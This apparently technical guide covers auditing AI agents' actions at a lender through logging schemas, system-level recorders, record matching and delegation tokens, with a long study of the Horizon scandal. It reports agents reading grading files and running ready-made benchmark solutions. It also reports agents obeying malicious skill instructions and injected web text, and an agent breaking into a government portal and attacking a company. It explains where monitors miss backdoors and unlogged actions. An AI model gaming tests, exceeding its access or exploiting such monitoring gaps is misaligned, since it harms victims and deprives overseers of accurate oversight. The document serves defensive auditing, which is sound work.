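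She can also use the restored context to test whether note B affects the agent's behavior. Suppose she runs the day 9 review 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the agent skips the payroll check in 19 of the runs with the note and in none of the runs without it, the note almost certainly changes how the agent handles this application. That result would be strong evidence of why the agent acted as it did on day 9, though not proof.

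As in any re-run, the agent should receive the logged tool results instead of calling the real tools. But the log has no results for calls the agent didn't make in the original run. In the runs without note B, the agent calls the payroll service, which it didn't do on day 9, so the log has no reply. The auditor can stop there, since she only wants to know whether the agent makes the call. To find out whether it would have approved the loan, she would have to invent a reply or get one from the payroll service herself.

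### What current schemas cover

A lender can take some of these fields from *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026), which proposes a logging format for agents that sorts events into three groups. Operational events are calls to the agent's own functions. Cognitive events contain prompts, replies and any reasoning that the model returns. Contextual events are the agent's interactions with outside systems, such as databases, files and stores of notes. Every event has its own identifier, a timestamp, and two more identifiers that link it to the rest of the run.

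AgentTrace wraps each of the agent's public functions in a logging function at runtime, so developers don't have to change the agent's code. The wrapper logs one event when the function starts and another when it ends or fails. If the wrapper can't write to the log, the agent continues anyway, which is sensible for debugging but not for recording overrides.

The wrapper saves summaries of each function's inputs and outputs, which may omit a detail that matters to an audit. AgentTrace would capture a note that the agent saved, but not one that an administrator typed into the file, because that edit doesn't pass through the agent. AlSayyad and colleagues describe the overhead as minimal but report no measurements of it or of how many events the system captures.

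OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common formats for monitoring data, has a more widely useful set of fields, called *Gen AI*. It has separate fields for the model that the software requested and the model that replied, which the lender could use to notice that its provider had switched versions. It also has a field for the seed, but notes that requests with the same seed are "more likely" to return the same result, so logging the seed doesn't guarantee an exact replay.

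Most of the content an auditor needs is optional. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only two fields in every record of an agent run, the type of operation and the provider's name. It requires some others under certain conditions, such as the agent's version when it is available. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that software records the full prompts, replies and tool results only if somebody turns this on. Even then, the software may let users filter or shorten the messages. Before relying on an OpenTelemetry log, an auditor should ask for one complete entry and check that it includes the prompt.

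Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the record of a memory search doesn't have to list the documents returned. If it does, each document should have at least an identifier and a relevance score, but the minimum doesn't include its text. If administrator 3 rewrote a note without changing its identifier, the entries before and after the edit could look identical. The lender should also log each note's version or a hash of its text.

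| What the auditor needs | AgentTrace | OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context as received | Prompts | Optional, and users may shorten it |
| Model and settings | Model name | Models requested and served, temperature, seed, agent version |
| Memory reads | Summary of the query or reply | Optional documents, with identifier and score |
| Memory writes | Agent's own writes, with no version field | No field |
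| Tool calls and results | Summaries | Optional |
| Delegated authority | No field | No field |
| Human approvals | No field | No field |

OpenTelemetry's fields are still changing. The agent conventions are marked "Development", and OpenTelemetry's notice *Moved* directs readers to a new repository for all of the project's generative AI work. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article on the software vendor TrueFoundry's website, Wang (2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. According to Wang, the conventions there now include memory operations, which would fill one of the gaps in the table. The lender should log which version of the conventions it used, because a later auditor may otherwise misread fields whose names have changed.

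The international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is further along. National standards bodies voted on a draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between 18 November 2025 and 10 February 2026. Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that the standard was still at the final-draft stage. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, lists the standard with a 2026 date, alongside a final draft of the European version.

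StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes a standard that contains common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. The description doesn't mention agents or memory, so following the standard may not give a lender a memory log.

A European companion standard, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and isn't specific to any industry. It went out for comment on 28 May 2026 and is due to be published on 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives a planned date of 14 June 2027 for the European version of the international standard. If both dates hold, the lender will have about six months to adapt its logs before its duties under the AI Act begin on 2 December 2027. The lender would be wise to start recording memory changes now, because it can rename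 fields later but can't recover changes it never logged.

### Storage, privacy and hidden reasoning

Storing every context can take little space, even though each call repeats most of the one before. Suppose the agent reviews 500 applications a day and makes 12 model calls for each. The first context has 8,000 tokens, and each later one has 2,000 more than the last. At about four bytes a token, the 12 contexts for one application take up 912 KB, so all 500 reviews take up 456 MB a day.

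The lender can instead store each piece of text once and log an ordered list of the pieces in each context. One review then takes about 120 KB, plus a little for the lists, and a day of reviews takes 60 MB. Over the five years the lender keeps its decision log, the total is about 110 GB, compared with 832 GB for full copies. Either amount fits on an ordinary disk, so storage is a poor reason to leave out the context. Scanned payslips would take more space, but the lender already archives them and can log a hash of each file instead.

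Monitoring tools often save space by keeping only a sample of runs, which is fine for measuring speed but bad for an audit. Suppose the agent itself saved the note on day 1, and the lender keeps a random 10% of runs. There is only a 1 in 100 chance that the lender kept both that run and the day 9 review. If the lender must sample, it should still keep every memory write and every run that ends in an override.

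Privacy is a better reason to keep less. The context of one review contains a person's name, employer, income and debts, and OpenTelemetry warns that logged messages are likely to contain personal information. Masking these details protects applicants but can destroy the evidence. If the lender masks employers' names, the auditor can't tell which applications the Halden Freight note applied to.

One compromise is to encrypt each applicant's text with a separate key and give the keys to a small team outside engineering. Most staff can then see that the agent read a document and called a tool, but not what the document said. If the law requires the lender to erase an applicant's data, the lender can destroy that applicant's key without breaking the rest of the log, but it can then no longer rebuild the applicant's context. The log also shouldn't contain plain hashes of short values such as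 incomes, because anyone could hash every plausible income and look for a match.

The lender can't rely on the provider for a full copy either, because the provider keeps requests for only 30 days. The lender has to save each context itself when the harness sends it. If the provider runs the agent and stores the conversation, the lender should export it as soon as each review ends.

The provider's copy is still useful while it lasts, because the lender's engineers can't alter it. A lender that asks its provider to store nothing gains privacy but loses this check on its own logs. If the provider offers to sign a hash of each request and reply, an auditor could verify the lender's copy without the provider keeping anyone's payslip.

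Some of the agent's reasoning may never reach the log. Bühler and colleagues note that some providers return reasoning only in encrypted form. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, which measures the length of the reasoning but doesn't record its content. The lender should keep any encrypted text in case the provider agrees to decrypt it during an investigation.

Readable reasoning would help, but it isn't always reliable. The agent might write "payslip looks genuine" without mentioning note B, even if that note led it to skip checking the payslip. Running the review with and without the note tests its influence directly, even when the reasoning is hidden. This requires the exact context and a model the provider still offers.

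## Checking an agent's own record against an outside one

The harness writes almost every field in an agent's log, so the log contains only what passes through the harness. The log usually has one entry for each action. If the action is to run a script, the entry holds the command and whatever text the script printed. The entry omits the files the script opened, the programs it started and the computers it contacted, even when the agent and the harness both work as intended.

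Suppose the lender's review agent runs a script called read_payslip to get the income from a scanned payslip.

| Trajectory | System-level record |
| --- | --- |
| Run read_payslip on application 48377, result "€2,600" | Started Python with the script |
| | Opened the scanned payslip |
| | Opened a list of employers |
| | Connected to an outside text-recognition service |
| | Wrote a temporary file |

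Only the script's author knew about the text-recognition service. The agent reported its action accurately, but the script sent a payslip to an outside company, which supplied the figure that decided the loan. If that company changed how it reads payslips, the lender's decisions could change without any entry in the trajectory.

Bühler and colleagues give a real example, in which an agent checked a bibliography for invented references. The agent's trajectory records one step as a single piece of code. The system-level record shows that this code connected 35 times to Crossref, a registry of academic publications, to look up seven titles.

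### How AgentSpy records a run

AgentSpy, published in October 2026, collects the outside record by running the agent on an isolated virtual machine. It prepares the machine before recording starts and copies out the results after recording stops, so installing software and collecting files don't appear among the agent's actions.

The recorders log system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or connect to another computer. They cover the agent and every program it starts, directly or through a script. A separate network monitor supplies the host names. To keep the record manageable, AgentSpy leaves out frequent calls that don't name a file, program or host. It also leaves out most calls on a file that is already open, so an auditor can tell that a script opened the employer list but not what it read there.

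AgentSpy then reduces each run to three lists: commands run, files read or written, and hosts contacted, each with a count. Fixed rules produce the lists, so the same record always gives the same summary.

To compare two runs, AgentSpy converts the counts in each list to shares of that list's total. If p_a(r) is the share of item r in run a, the similarity of runs a and b is

sim(a, b) = Σ min(p_a(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(p_a(r), p_b(r))

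where both sums cover every item that appears in either run. The result is 1 if the shares are identical and 0 if the runs have nothing in common. AgentSpy averages it over the three lists.

Suppose one review contacts the payroll service three times and the document archive once, so their shares of its contacts are 0.75 and 0.25. A second review makes the same contacts and also contacts an unknown host four times, so the shares are 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5. Adding up the smaller share for each host gives 0.5, and adding up the larger gives 1.5, so the similarity of the two host lists is 0.5 divided by 1.5, or about 0.33.

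A single bad contact may barely change the similarity score. If the unknown host accounts for one contact in 100 and the rest keep their proportions, the score is 0.98. An auditor looking for one unlogged action should search the lists for new items instead of relying on the score.

Bühler and colleagues tested the score on 77 tasks from SkillsBench, a set of agent tasks in fields such as software and mathematics. They ran each task three times with each of three recent models, using the same harness throughout. They compared sets of three runs of one task with mixed sets, in which one or two runs came from another task. In 92.2% of comparisons, the runs in the same-task set were more alike than those in the mixed set. With one of the models, the average similarity was 0.60 for same-task sets and 0.30 for mixed ones.

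This test was fairly easy because the researchers chose the other task from those whose instructions differed most. The result shows that the summary captures what kind of work an agent did. The lender would need to distinguish an ordinary payslip review from one with an extra step, which is harder.

### Behaviour that passed the tests

Checking only the final result can miss much of what an agent did. Bühler and colleagues took the 88 task-model combinations in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers independently read AgentSpy's report on each combination and flagged it if any of the three runs showed the behaviour in question.

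| Behaviour in at least one of the three runs | Combinations flagged | Share of 88 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity unrelated to the task | 16 | 18% |
| Of these, reading the files used for grading | 6 | 7% |
| Reaching the result without the developers' guidance | 15 | 17% |

Much of the behaviour counted in the 18% was less serious than that figure makes it sound. The most common kind, found in eight combinations, was contacting a service that the task didn't call for, such as searching the web for a suspicious reference. In five combinations, the agent looked at parts of the machine outside its own folder.

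Reading the grading files is more serious, because passing the test then doesn't show that the agent can do the work. All six cases came from one model, so the 7% is weak evidence about agents in general. An agent using the same model ran the benchmark's ready-made solution in two combinations. The lender could have the same problem if it tested its review agent on old applications and left the underwriters' final decisions on the same machine. The agent could copy those decisions and score perfectly, and the lender could detect this only from the list of opened files.

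The developers' guidance came as "skills", which are folders of instructions and helper scripts. In 14 of the 15 flagged combinations, the agent ignored some or all of the files. An agent can ignore them and still be right, as the agent with the bibliography was. But if a lender's written procedure requires the agent to check payslips with the payroll service, a correct decision doesn't show that the agent checked them.

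The two researchers disagreed on only two of the 88 combinations, but they worked from the same reports. The system-level record showed which files an agent had opened, but when the agent's purpose was unclear, the researchers turned to its own account in the trajectory.

### Rules for forbidden actions

AgentSpy can also raise an alert on a single system call. Its rules cover four kinds of action:

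- reading passwords, keys and other secrets
- changing or deleting files outside the agent's own folder
- running programs from untrusted places or gaining extra privileges
- contacting a host that isn't on an approved list

Each alert identifies the rule, the call and the program that made the call, so the auditor can check the evidence without asking a language model to interpret it.

To test the rules, Bühler and colleagues used skills that told the agent to run a malicious script. They chose one case from each of five attack categories and ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction, and AgentSpy flagged 14 of those 18. It missed all four backdoor attacks and caught every attack in the other categories (data theft, data destruction, denial of service and malware).

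None of the 50 runs produced a false alarm, but only 32 of them had no attack to detect. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 9%, 32 runs would produce none about 5% of the time. At the lender's 500 agent reviews a day, a 9% rate would mean 45 false alarms daily, so the lender should measure the rate on its own work first. The test also used only one model, and one case per category is too few to show how well the rules detect that category.

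AgentSpy missed the backdoor because the script changed a setting inside the agent's permitted folder, and the change would do harm only later. Similarly, if the review agent saves the day 1 note about Halden Freight in its own notes file, saving it breaks none of the four rules, even though the note changes a loan decision on day 9.

The lender could add a rule that reports every change to the notes file, not just the agent's. AgentSpy's recorder for comparing runs follows only the agent's account and the programs the agent starts, so it would miss an edit that administrator 3 made in a text editor.

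Bühler and colleagues found no significant slowdown from the monitoring, but they could easily have missed one of a few per cent. They ran each of 12 tasks only ten times with monitoring and ten times without it, and the standard deviation of the running time was between 7% and 85% of the median.

The outside record is complete at the boundary of the machine only if the recorder keeps up under load. The auditor should therefore check the recorder's count of lost events for each run before concluding that an agent didn't do something.

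### Adding the model's messages

A list of files and hosts doesn't show what the agent was trying to do. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a recorder that also captures the messages between the agent and its model. These messages are encrypted on the network, so the recorder reads them on the agent's machine, at the point where the software encrypts or decrypts them. This requires no change to the harness.

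AgentSight links each system event to a model reply by tracing which program started which, looking for events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a reply, and searching the calls that follow for file names, web addresses or commands from the reply. It then uses a second language model to assess whether the agent's actions in the linked record fit its task.

Recording the model's decrypted replies gives the auditor a second copy to check against the agent's own record. Dai and colleagues made a harness add an invented sentence to its trajectory. The sentence caused no system call, so a list of commands, files and hosts couldn't expose it, but a copy of the decrypted reply could.

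The evidence that AgentSight detects problems comes from three case studies. In one, hidden text on a web page led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model identified the attack. In another, an agent kept repeating a search that failed each time. In the third, six agents on one software project were blocking each other's access to files. Zheng and colleagues don't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The second model could also make mistakes, and text in the trace could mislead it, since it reads whatever the agent read.

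The measured slowdown on three programming tasks ranged from 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. Each task was run three times with AgentSight and three times without. Agents' running times varied so much in the AgentSpy experiments that differences this small may be due to chance. The figures also don't account for the second model's analysis.

### Recording at the gateway

The lender could use TraceAegis to find the missing payroll check, but it records less because its gateway logs only the agent's tool calls and their results. It would record that the agent called read_payslip and received "€2,600", but not that the script contacted an outside company. It would also miss anything the agent did without going through the gateway.

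In return, the lender could use it with an agent that runs on a supplier's machine, where the lender can't install a recorder, as long as the tool calls pass through the lender's gateway. Tool calls are also easier to interpret than system calls, since a single tool call such as "Ask the payroll service about this payslip" may produce hundreds of system calls.

TraceAegis uses a language model to turn past runs into rules and to check new runs against them, so its accuracy depends on the model. Across the five models Liu and colleagues tried, the F1 score ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 on the healthcare set and from 0.74 to 0.94 on the procurement set. (The paper's introduction swaps the two best scores.) On procurement, TraceAegis caught all 150 runs with an unfamiliar order of calls with every model. When the order was familiar but the content was wrong, it caught at most 130 of 150. It would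 probably notice a skipped payroll check more reliably than a payroll check on the wrong employee.

In a trial at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 planted changes to the sequence of calls. Liu and colleagues don't report how many false alarms it raised in that trial or what it cost to run. TraceAegis's best scores on the healthcare set imply about 10 false alarms for every 300 normal runs. At that rate, the lender would get about 17 a day.

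| | AgentSpy | AgentSight | TraceAegis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it records | Programs, files and hosts | Programs, files, connections and model messages | Tool calls and their results |
| What it misses | Reasons for an action, and work on other machines | Work on other machines | Actions inside a tool or outside the gateway |
| Reported slowdown | None that was significant in ten runs | 2.9% on average | Not reported |
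| Evidence of detection | 14 of 18 attacks | Three case studies | 132 of 140 planted changes |

For overrides, the lender would do best to record both the tool calls and the system calls. The auditor can use the tool calls to see which step the agent reported taking, and the system calls to see what happened on the machine during that step.

### Matching the two records

The auditor can match a trajectory with a system-level record in five steps.

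1. Line up the clocks. The harness runs a harmless command with a unique name at the start and end of each review. If the trajectory lists it at 14:07:10.0 and the operating system at 14:07:10.8, she subtracts 0.8 seconds from the system times.
2. Build a family tree of programs. The operating system gives each running program, or process, a number and records the number of the process that started it. It reuses old numbers, so she identifies each process by its number and start time together.
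3. Find each command from the trajectory in the tree, using its full text, including the file names. If the same command appears twice, she uses the time to decide which is which.
4. Assign to that command everything its process and its descendants did, however long they took.
5. List whatever is left over in either record and explain it.

Time alone is a poor way to match. Suppose other software on the agent's machine runs read_payslip twice a minute on average, and the auditor accepts any start of the script within 500 milliseconds of the trajectory's entry. If the agent's own command never ran, the chance of a false match is

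1 − e^(−2 × 0.5/60) = 0.017

If none of a day's 6,000 commands had run, there would still be about 100 false matches. Widening the window to a minute raises the chance of a false match to 0.86 per command. Requiring the application number to match as well removes nearly all false matches.

A short window also misses delayed actions. If read_payslip waits ten seconds before it contacts the text-recognition service, the contact falls outside AgentSight's 500-millisecond window, but the process family tree still connects it to the command.

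The leftovers have several possible explanations, many of them innocent.

| What is left over | Possible explanations |
| --- | --- |
| A command in the trajectory with no matching process | The harness rejected the command, it ran on another machine, the recorder lost the event, or the entry is false |
| A process in the agent's family tree with no matching command | The harness did its own housekeeping, dropped the agent's entry, or left an earlier command running |
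| A host that the command wouldn't normally contact | An update check, a script that nobody reviewed, or data sent without permission |

Some commands never start a process. A shell, the program that accepts typed commands, can change folders by itself, and many harnesses edit files directly. The auditor matches such an edit to a file that the harness opened for writing. She can identify the harness's routine activity, such as contacting the model provider, by running it once with an empty task and noting what it does.

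The family tree of processes misses work that the agent passes to a program that was already running. If the agent sends a command to the lender's database, the database writes the new decision. The database isn't a descendant of the agent, so the system-level record shows only that the agent connected to it. The auditor has to find that connection in the database's own log, using the time and the connection's port number. Similarly, if the agent schedules a script to run later, the scheduler starts it, so the script isn't a descendant of the agent either. The auditor can catch this by treating every change to the schedule as an action and following the script it names.

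The recorder has to run under an account that the agent can't use, and it should send its records to another machine. The recording points that Zheng and colleagues call "tamper-proof" stay that way only while the agent has no administrator rights. A system-level record also shows an account and a process, which may not be enough to tell who was using a borrowed login.

### Actions on other machines

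A record kept on the agent's machine can't show what happens on a remote service. If the review agent sends an override to the decision system, the local record contains the connection and its time, but not whether the system changed one application or forty. Decrypting the traffic would show the agent's request, but not what the remote system did in response.

Some tools leave even less evidence on the local machine. If the model provider runs a web search for the agent on its own servers, the only local traffic is the usual exchange with the provider, so the search could contact any number of sites without adding a host to AgentSpy's list.

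The lender can have the harness attach a unique identifier to every tool call it sends to the lender's own services. The decision system, the document archive and the booking system would each log the identifier. The auditor can then match calls to changes in both directions, as she does with bookings and approvals. A call with no matching change may have failed, while a change made through the agent's account with no matching call in the trajectory may be an unlogged intervention.

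Outside companies may not store the lender's identifier. The lender can ask them to do so in the contract, or at least ask how long they keep their request records. If neither is possible, the auditor should report the remote part of the action as unobserved.

### How long detection took in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 show how much the delay depends on who compares the records. In June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms this happened during internal training and evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

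| Event | Australian Eastern time | Days since the access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent gains access | 19 June, about 4–5 a.m. | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | 83 |
| Services Australia's security staff see the email | 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | 84 |
| They confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

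TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the agent's access to 18 June and gives the delay before the notification as 84 days. That count runs from the US date of the access to the Australian date of the notification email, 10 September. Using one time zone gives 83 days. An auditor can make the same mistake when joining logs from two countries.

Detection took up to 54 of those days and reporting took the other 29. OpenAI found the access in a retrospective review that, according to Information Age, covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company therefore had a record of the access in its own systems for weeks before anyone found it. It started the review only because of the other incident, the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

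The Australian government's systems didn't detect the breach either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why.

The first account of an incident may also be wrong. OpenAI said in a September email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. It later said the model had retrieved credentials, among other things, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Services Australia would have needed its own records from June to check either version.

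Hugging Face noticed the attack against it before OpenAI did. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers the attack, which took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and the FBI had been alerted. OpenAI's discovery came a week after the attack ended, a much shorter delay than in the Medicare case, probably because a victim was already looking for the source.

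After 54 days, the lender's firewall record and the model provider's record of requests would both be gone, but the lender could keep AgentSpy's short summaries for years. At 5 KB a review, five years of summaries would take less than 5 GB.

Records shorten the delay only if somebody compares them. In advice published on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, recommends monitoring an agent's activities and system interactions throughout a task, with alerts for unauthorised behaviour and a way to stop the agent. Almost all the lender's approved loans reach the booking system on the same day, so a nightly comparison would usually come too late to stop a payment. The lender could instead match the records as soon as each review ends, and hold the override until somebody has explained any unknown host or missing step.

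## Establishing whether a person, a script or an AI agent acted

Even when every record shows that an override came through underwriter 27's login, the auditor knows only which account it was recorded under. The user could have been underwriter 27, a colleague with her password, a support engineer, a script or the review agent. A software fault could also have produced the entry without anyone acting. Treating an account name as proof of who acted can do serious harm, as it did in the British Post Office's Horizon scandal.

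### What Fujitsu's staff could change

The Post Office introduced Horizon, a computerised accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches in 2000. The Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran the branches responsible for shortfalls in their accounts. *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (Holroyde, 2021) dealt with 42 people who had been convicted of crimes of dishonesty in prosecutions by the Post Office or its predecessors. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the convictions.

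The most detailed findings about access to the accounts come from an earlier civil case that a group of subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, Fraser (2019) found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, edit and delete data in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Post Office staff could only insert transactions, and only while physically in the branch.

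According to Computer Weekly's *Remote access is the Post Office’s known unknown*, the Post Office had denied this in 2015, telling a parliamentary committee that nobody, including Fujitsu, had a function to edit, manipulate or remove a transaction once Horizon had recorded it. The *Claimants’ Written Opening for Trial of Horizon Issues*, from the subpostmasters' side, quotes a public denial from the same year.

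Yet notes of a 2010 meeting, which at least one Post Office employee attended, include a proposal for Fujitsu to write a value into branch accounts by hand. They also include a warning that this could lead to questions of "tampering", and the group recommended a different solution. Fraser did not decide who at the Post Office knew what, or when.

### Whose name the changes carried

Until 2010, Horizon stored each transaction as a message on the branch's terminals, called counters, and copied it to a data centre. Software called Riposte added a counter number, a user ID and a time to each message.

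Support staff could insert a transaction using the number of a real counter in the branch. If the subpostmaster was logged in at that counter, Riposte attached the subpostmaster's user ID to the inserted message. If nobody was logged in, it left the ID blank. Torsten Godeseth, a senior Fujitsu witness, at first wrongly stated that any transaction inserted by support staff would have a counter number above 32, which would have made it easy to recognise because branch counters had lower numbers.

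Fujitsu's staff had ways to mark their insertions. They might record a correction to counter 1 under the number 11 if the branch had no counter 11. They could also add a comment with the number of the incident report. The comment would be in the audit data, which subpostmasters couldn't see and the Post Office had to request from Fujitsu. A subpostmaster accused of causing a shortfall could therefore see a record with the wrong name while the audit data held a better one.

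Fraser (2019), in *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, explains that messages from the counters passed through Riposte on their way to the audit store. If Riposte had already attached the subpostmaster's ID to an inserted message, even a perfectly preserved copy in the audit store would carry the wrong person's ID.

In 2007, Fujitsu planned to correct an error in Horizon, which had recorded the sale of 1,000 US dollars, worth £484, without a matching payment. Fujitsu would insert an equal and opposite transaction, with a comment that the branch couldn't see. An employee wrote in the incident report that "it's best that the branch is not advised". The Post Office authorised the correction, but the person responsible for the accounts wasn't meant to know about it.

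Afterwards, the branch showed a loss of $1,000, which a Fujitsu employee called genuine. Fraser rejected that explanation and found that the correction had made matters worse. The Post Office's barrister explained the figures differently, but no witness supported his account and nobody produced the inserted message. An auditor should keep the exact text of every correction, because a description of the intended change doesn't establish what somebody inserted.

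The incident reports could also attribute a fault to the wrong party. In 2010, a system crash during a transfer left one branch £4,000 short. Fujitsu corrected the accounts, but an entry in the report listed the cause as "General – User". Fraser found nothing in the records to suggest that the user had caused the problem.

A software fault can leave records that look like a person's actions. In 2015, a subpostmaster at the Dalmellington branch recorded a transfer of £8,000, and a fault turned it into £32,000, as though she had entered it four times. Fujitsu then found 112 possible cases of the same fault over about five years, 108 of which had been corrected at the time. According to Fraser, the affected subpostmasters didn't ultimately have to pay for these shortfalls, but neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office had recognised the fault for years.

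### What the access logs recorded

Fujitsu's logs of its most powerful users couldn't settle who had changed what.

| Period | What the logs recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Before 2009 | No logs existed |
| 2009 to July 2015 | When a user logged on and off |
| After July 2015 | More, but both sides' experts agreed that it was not useful evidence of remote access |

The experts also agreed that anyone with the APPSUP role could do more or less anything to the data. Everyone in Fujitsu's specialist support team had this role for many years, although internal documents recorded that they shouldn't. The auditors Ernst & Young reported weak controls in 2011, and Fujitsu was slow to correct them.

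Jason Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, counted 2,175 uses of the role between 2009 and 2019. Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, equated this to about one person using it each working day. These figures don't show how often anyone altered accounts. A support engineer might have changed nothing in one session and the accounts of forty branches in the next, and a log of start and end times would not show the difference.

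Staff also filled in change requests, which gave more detail. But they wrote a substantial share of these after making the change, and in many cases the person who requested a change also monitored it.

Even a tool's name didn't reliably show what it had done. Fujitsu used one correction tool 2,297 times. According to its design document, the tool was meant only to insert new rows, but all except one of these uses updated existing rows, mostly to unlock a branch's stock records. Godeseth agreed that staff had gone "way beyond" the design. The Post Office's solicitors said that the updates didn't affect branch accounts.

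The truth about the user IDs came out because Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu support engineer who had done the work, gave evidence that contradicted the company's account. Fujitsu's witnesses corrected their statements in early 2019. Godeseth had relied on a colleague and hadn't known the truth until then. Cross-examination and the incident reports revealed much of the rest. According to Computer Weekly, Stephen Parker, who had managed the support team, later told the public inquiry that control of remote access had depended on trusting staff to follow the policy.

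An auditor at the lender should therefore interview the people who make repairs as well as their managers. When she tests each route with a harmless change, she should also check whose name appears in every copy of the record.

Fraser left the individual claims for later trials. His findings mean that a subpostmaster's ID beside an entry didn't establish whether the subpostmaster or Fujitsu had made it.

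### An agent with somebody else's login

The lender has the same fault when its review agent uses underwriter 27's login. The decision log accurately records a valid login, but a reader will think underwriter 27 made the decision.

Shared service accounts, which are meant for programs rather than people, cause a similar problem. Fourteen engineers can read the password for the scoring software's account, so an entry under that account has at least fifteen possible sources, counting the software itself. If the lender also lets two AI agents use the account, there are at least seventeen.

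The first remedy is to give each agent its own account and take away its access to anyone else's. The agent's account should have a named owner, and the log should include an identifier for each run, because an agent that reviews 500 applications a day could have acted under different instructions in different runs. If an engineer can read the agent's password, however, the account name alone can't establish whether the engineer or the agent acted.

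A separate account also doesn't record whose authority the agent was using, but a delegation token can. A token is a short piece of data, usually signed, that a program presents instead of a password. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet specification published in 2020 as RFC 8693, describes a token with one field for the person whose authority is being used and another for the party using it.

At the lender, the exchange could work like this:

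1. Underwriter 27 signs in and asks the agent to review application 48377.
2. The agent sends the lender's identity server proof of her permission and its own credential.
3. The server checks both and issues a token that expires after ten minutes. The token names underwriter 27 as the subject and the review agent as the actor, and allows an override only on that application.
4. The decision system checks the token and writes both names in the log.

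RFC 8693 distinguishes delegation, in which the token names both the person and the agent acting for them, from impersonation, in which the receiving system can't tell the agent from the person. The specification supports both, so a lender can follow it and still produce misleading log entries. The decision system might also receive a token with both names and log only the person's. The auditor should inspect a real log entry as well as the token.

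If the review agent passes work to a document reader, the token can list the earlier actors in a chain. The list shows how authority was passed on, but not whether each agent followed its instructions. Someone who steals an ordinary token can use it until it expires. The lender can reduce this risk by tying the token to a secret key that never leaves the agent's machine.

The third remedy is to link each override to the session in which it happened. Suppose underwriter 27's account has two sessions open at 14:07. She started one on her laptop at 08:55 with a physical security key, and the other began on the agent's server at 14:02. If the override entry includes a session number, the auditor can tell which session the override came from. Recording the number takes little work and helps while the lender is still replacing borrowed logins.

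Standards for agents are less settled than those for ordinary logins. In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published for comment a concept paper on identity and authorization for software and AI agents. The paper proposed a project to show how organisations could apply existing standards, including OAuth, to agents, but it imposes no requirements. The lender can already use RFC 8693, but it must decide for itself what counts as one agent, for example whether a new model version needs a new identity.

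None of these remedies works well if the agent runs inside underwriter 27's own browser. It then uses her session on her laptop, and the lender's server may receive the same requests as when she clicks the buttons herself. A system-level record from the laptop could show whether she or the agent acted. Without one, the auditor has to judge from behaviour alone.

### Speed, regularity and working hours

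Speed is the easiest behaviour to measure. If an override arrives one second after the case opens, no person can have read the payslip in that session. But an underwriter may have read it earlier, and an agent can delay its override. A fast override is therefore better evidence that no person reviewed the case in that session than that an agent made the override.

Regularity can reveal a script. The auditor divides the standard deviation of the gaps between actions by their average:

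v = s / m

Let v be the standard deviation of the gaps between actions divided by their mean. A script that acts every 60 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, has a v of 0.03, while an underwriter whose gaps average 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 18 minutes, has a v of 0.9. Agents are harder to recognise because their replies vary in length and they may retry failed steps. In the AgentSpy experiments, running times on one task varied almost as much as the underwriter's gaps.

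Input events are the key presses, clicks and pointer movements that a browser reports to a web page. A script that sends requests straight to the server produces none. An agent that controls a browser may click a button without moving the pointer to it, or fill in a whole field at once. People produce similar patterns when they paste text, use keyboard shortcuts or rely on assistive software. Browsers mark clicks created by a page's own code as untrusted, but clicks sent through the browser's automation tools can carry the same trusted mark as a person's.

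The time of an action helps show who or what acted only when the auditor compares it with another record, such as an on-call rota. For example, an override attributed to an underwriter at 03:00 is suspicious if that underwriter works days and was not on call. Activity during working hours is weak evidence that a person acted, because agents often run when people ask them to.

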